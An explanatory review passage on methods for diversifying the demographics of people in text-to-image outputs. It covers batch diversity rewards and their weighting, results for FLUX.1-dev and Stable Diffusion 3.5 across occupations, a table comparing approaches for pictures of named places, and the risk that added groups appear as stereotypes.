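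If every picture clearly shows one group, the expected reward for a batch of k pictures is the expected number of groups in it:

expected number of groups = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᵏ]

Here qᵢ is the probability that a picture shows group i. The sum is highest when all groups are equally likely. On the imaginary island, the groups make up 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the population. Four pictures from a generator that matched those shares would show 2.56 groups on average, compared with 2.73 if all groups were equally likely. The reward therefore pushes the generator away from the island's population shares.

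A developer can give some groups more weight, but using population shares as the weights doesn't reproduce those shares in the pictures. With batches of four, it would give the island's smallest group less than 4% of the pictures instead of 10%. To match the census, the weights would have to be about 3.4, 2.1, 1.4 and 1. These figures follow from the paper's formula for an idealised generator. The paper's experiments with people used equal weights.

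Researchers trained two generators on prompts for a person's face, then tested them on 200 occupations with 16 pictures each. In one example, the original FLUX.1-dev model drew bookkeepers as 12 White and four Latino people, 13 of them women. After training, it drew seven White, two Black, three Asian, one Indian and three Latino people, nine of them men.

Across all occupations, the total variation distance from equal racial shares fell from 0.49 to 0.34 in FLUX.1-dev. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, whose training used eight times as many pictures, it fell from 0.40 to 0.18. These figures come from a classifier that wasn't used in training. Image quality scores stayed about the same. The improvement was smaller when prompts were worded differently, such as "a professional headshot of a bookkeeper".

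Individual batches improved less than the totals. Only 19% of Stable Diffusion's batches of 16 included all five racial groups, up from 9%. If every occupation had the same racial mix as the total, about 65% of batches would have included all five. Much of the balance in the totals therefore comes from different occupations over-representing different groups, so someone who asks only for bookkeepers may still see a skewed set.

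### One picture of a named place

The table compares how these methods would handle a request for a single picture, and how far they have been tested with places.

| Method | Who sets the target | A request for one picture | Tests with places | Where group labels enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from Wikipedia | The retrieved passages | The right groups in one scene, if the facts are correct | Historical events only | The prompt |
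| Random numbers | The tool's designer | A random draw | US skin tones, but no place in the prompt | Nowhere; the prompt describes skin tone |
| Target-based prompting | The user | The largest group, if shares are rounded | None | The prompt |
| SDXL-Inc | The user | A random draw | The Eiffel Tower prompt | The training pictures |
| MPR training | Whoever chooses the reference | A draw with changed odds | None | The labels used in training |
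| Batch reward | The developer | A draw with changed odds | None | The scoring |

Target-based prompting multiplies each group's share by the number of pictures and rounds the result. For one picture of a doctor, the 55.2% share for White doctors rounds to one and the other shares round to zero, so every user who asked for one picture would get a White doctor. Choosing the group at random, weighted by these shares, would fix this. The portraits that many users receive would together approximate the right mix, even though no single portrait can represent a population.

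Among the methods that set shares, only the random-number tool was tested against a real country's population. The others could in principle be set to match a census, but someone would have to supply the right figures and categories. For Australia, SDXL-Inc would need a set of weights for First Nations people, because none of its six racial categories includes them. The batch reward can't help a group that the original model never draws, because there would be no pictures of that group to reward.

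Naming a place can also interfere with the correction. AlDahoul and colleagues tried a second method, in which GPT-4 adds a random race to prompts that don't specify one. The instructions tell GPT-4 to check for countries and nationalities along with races, so it might treat "an accountant in Brazil" as already specified and leave the generator's default in place.

An experiment on gender by Onoda and colleagues shows that a correction may not carry over to other prompts. Before training, FLUX.1-dev produced 91% women for the training prompts and 65% men for the occupation prompts used in the test. Training raised the share of men for the training prompts but left it at 65% for the occupation prompts. A competing method raised the share of men for the occupation prompts to 71%. A correction for "a person" could fail in the same way for "a person from Papua New Guinea" if the images for the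 two prompts are skewed in opposite directions.

None of these studies tested whether the added groups appeared as stereotypes. The risk is most direct when the label goes into the prompt, since the word "Indigenous" alone made Stable Diffusion XL add traditional headgear. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that their labels could change people's clothing, expressions or surroundings, but they didn't measure this. Prompt rewriters can also add clichés.

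Stereotypes may still appear when the prompt leaves out the group label. SDXL-Inc was trained on pictures that Stable Diffusion XL made with group labels, so it could reproduce that model's near-identical bearded Middle Eastern men. AlDahoul and colleagues reduced this similarity in a separate model. The batch reward could also reinforce stereotypes by favouring the most typical-looking faces, because its scorer compares each picture with phrases such as "a photo of an African person" and counts only the best match.

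MPR could detect some of these stereotypes if its questions covered more than gender, age and race. An auditor could ask "is this an Indigenous person in traditional dress?" about both the generated images and everyday photographs from the same place, then compare the answers.
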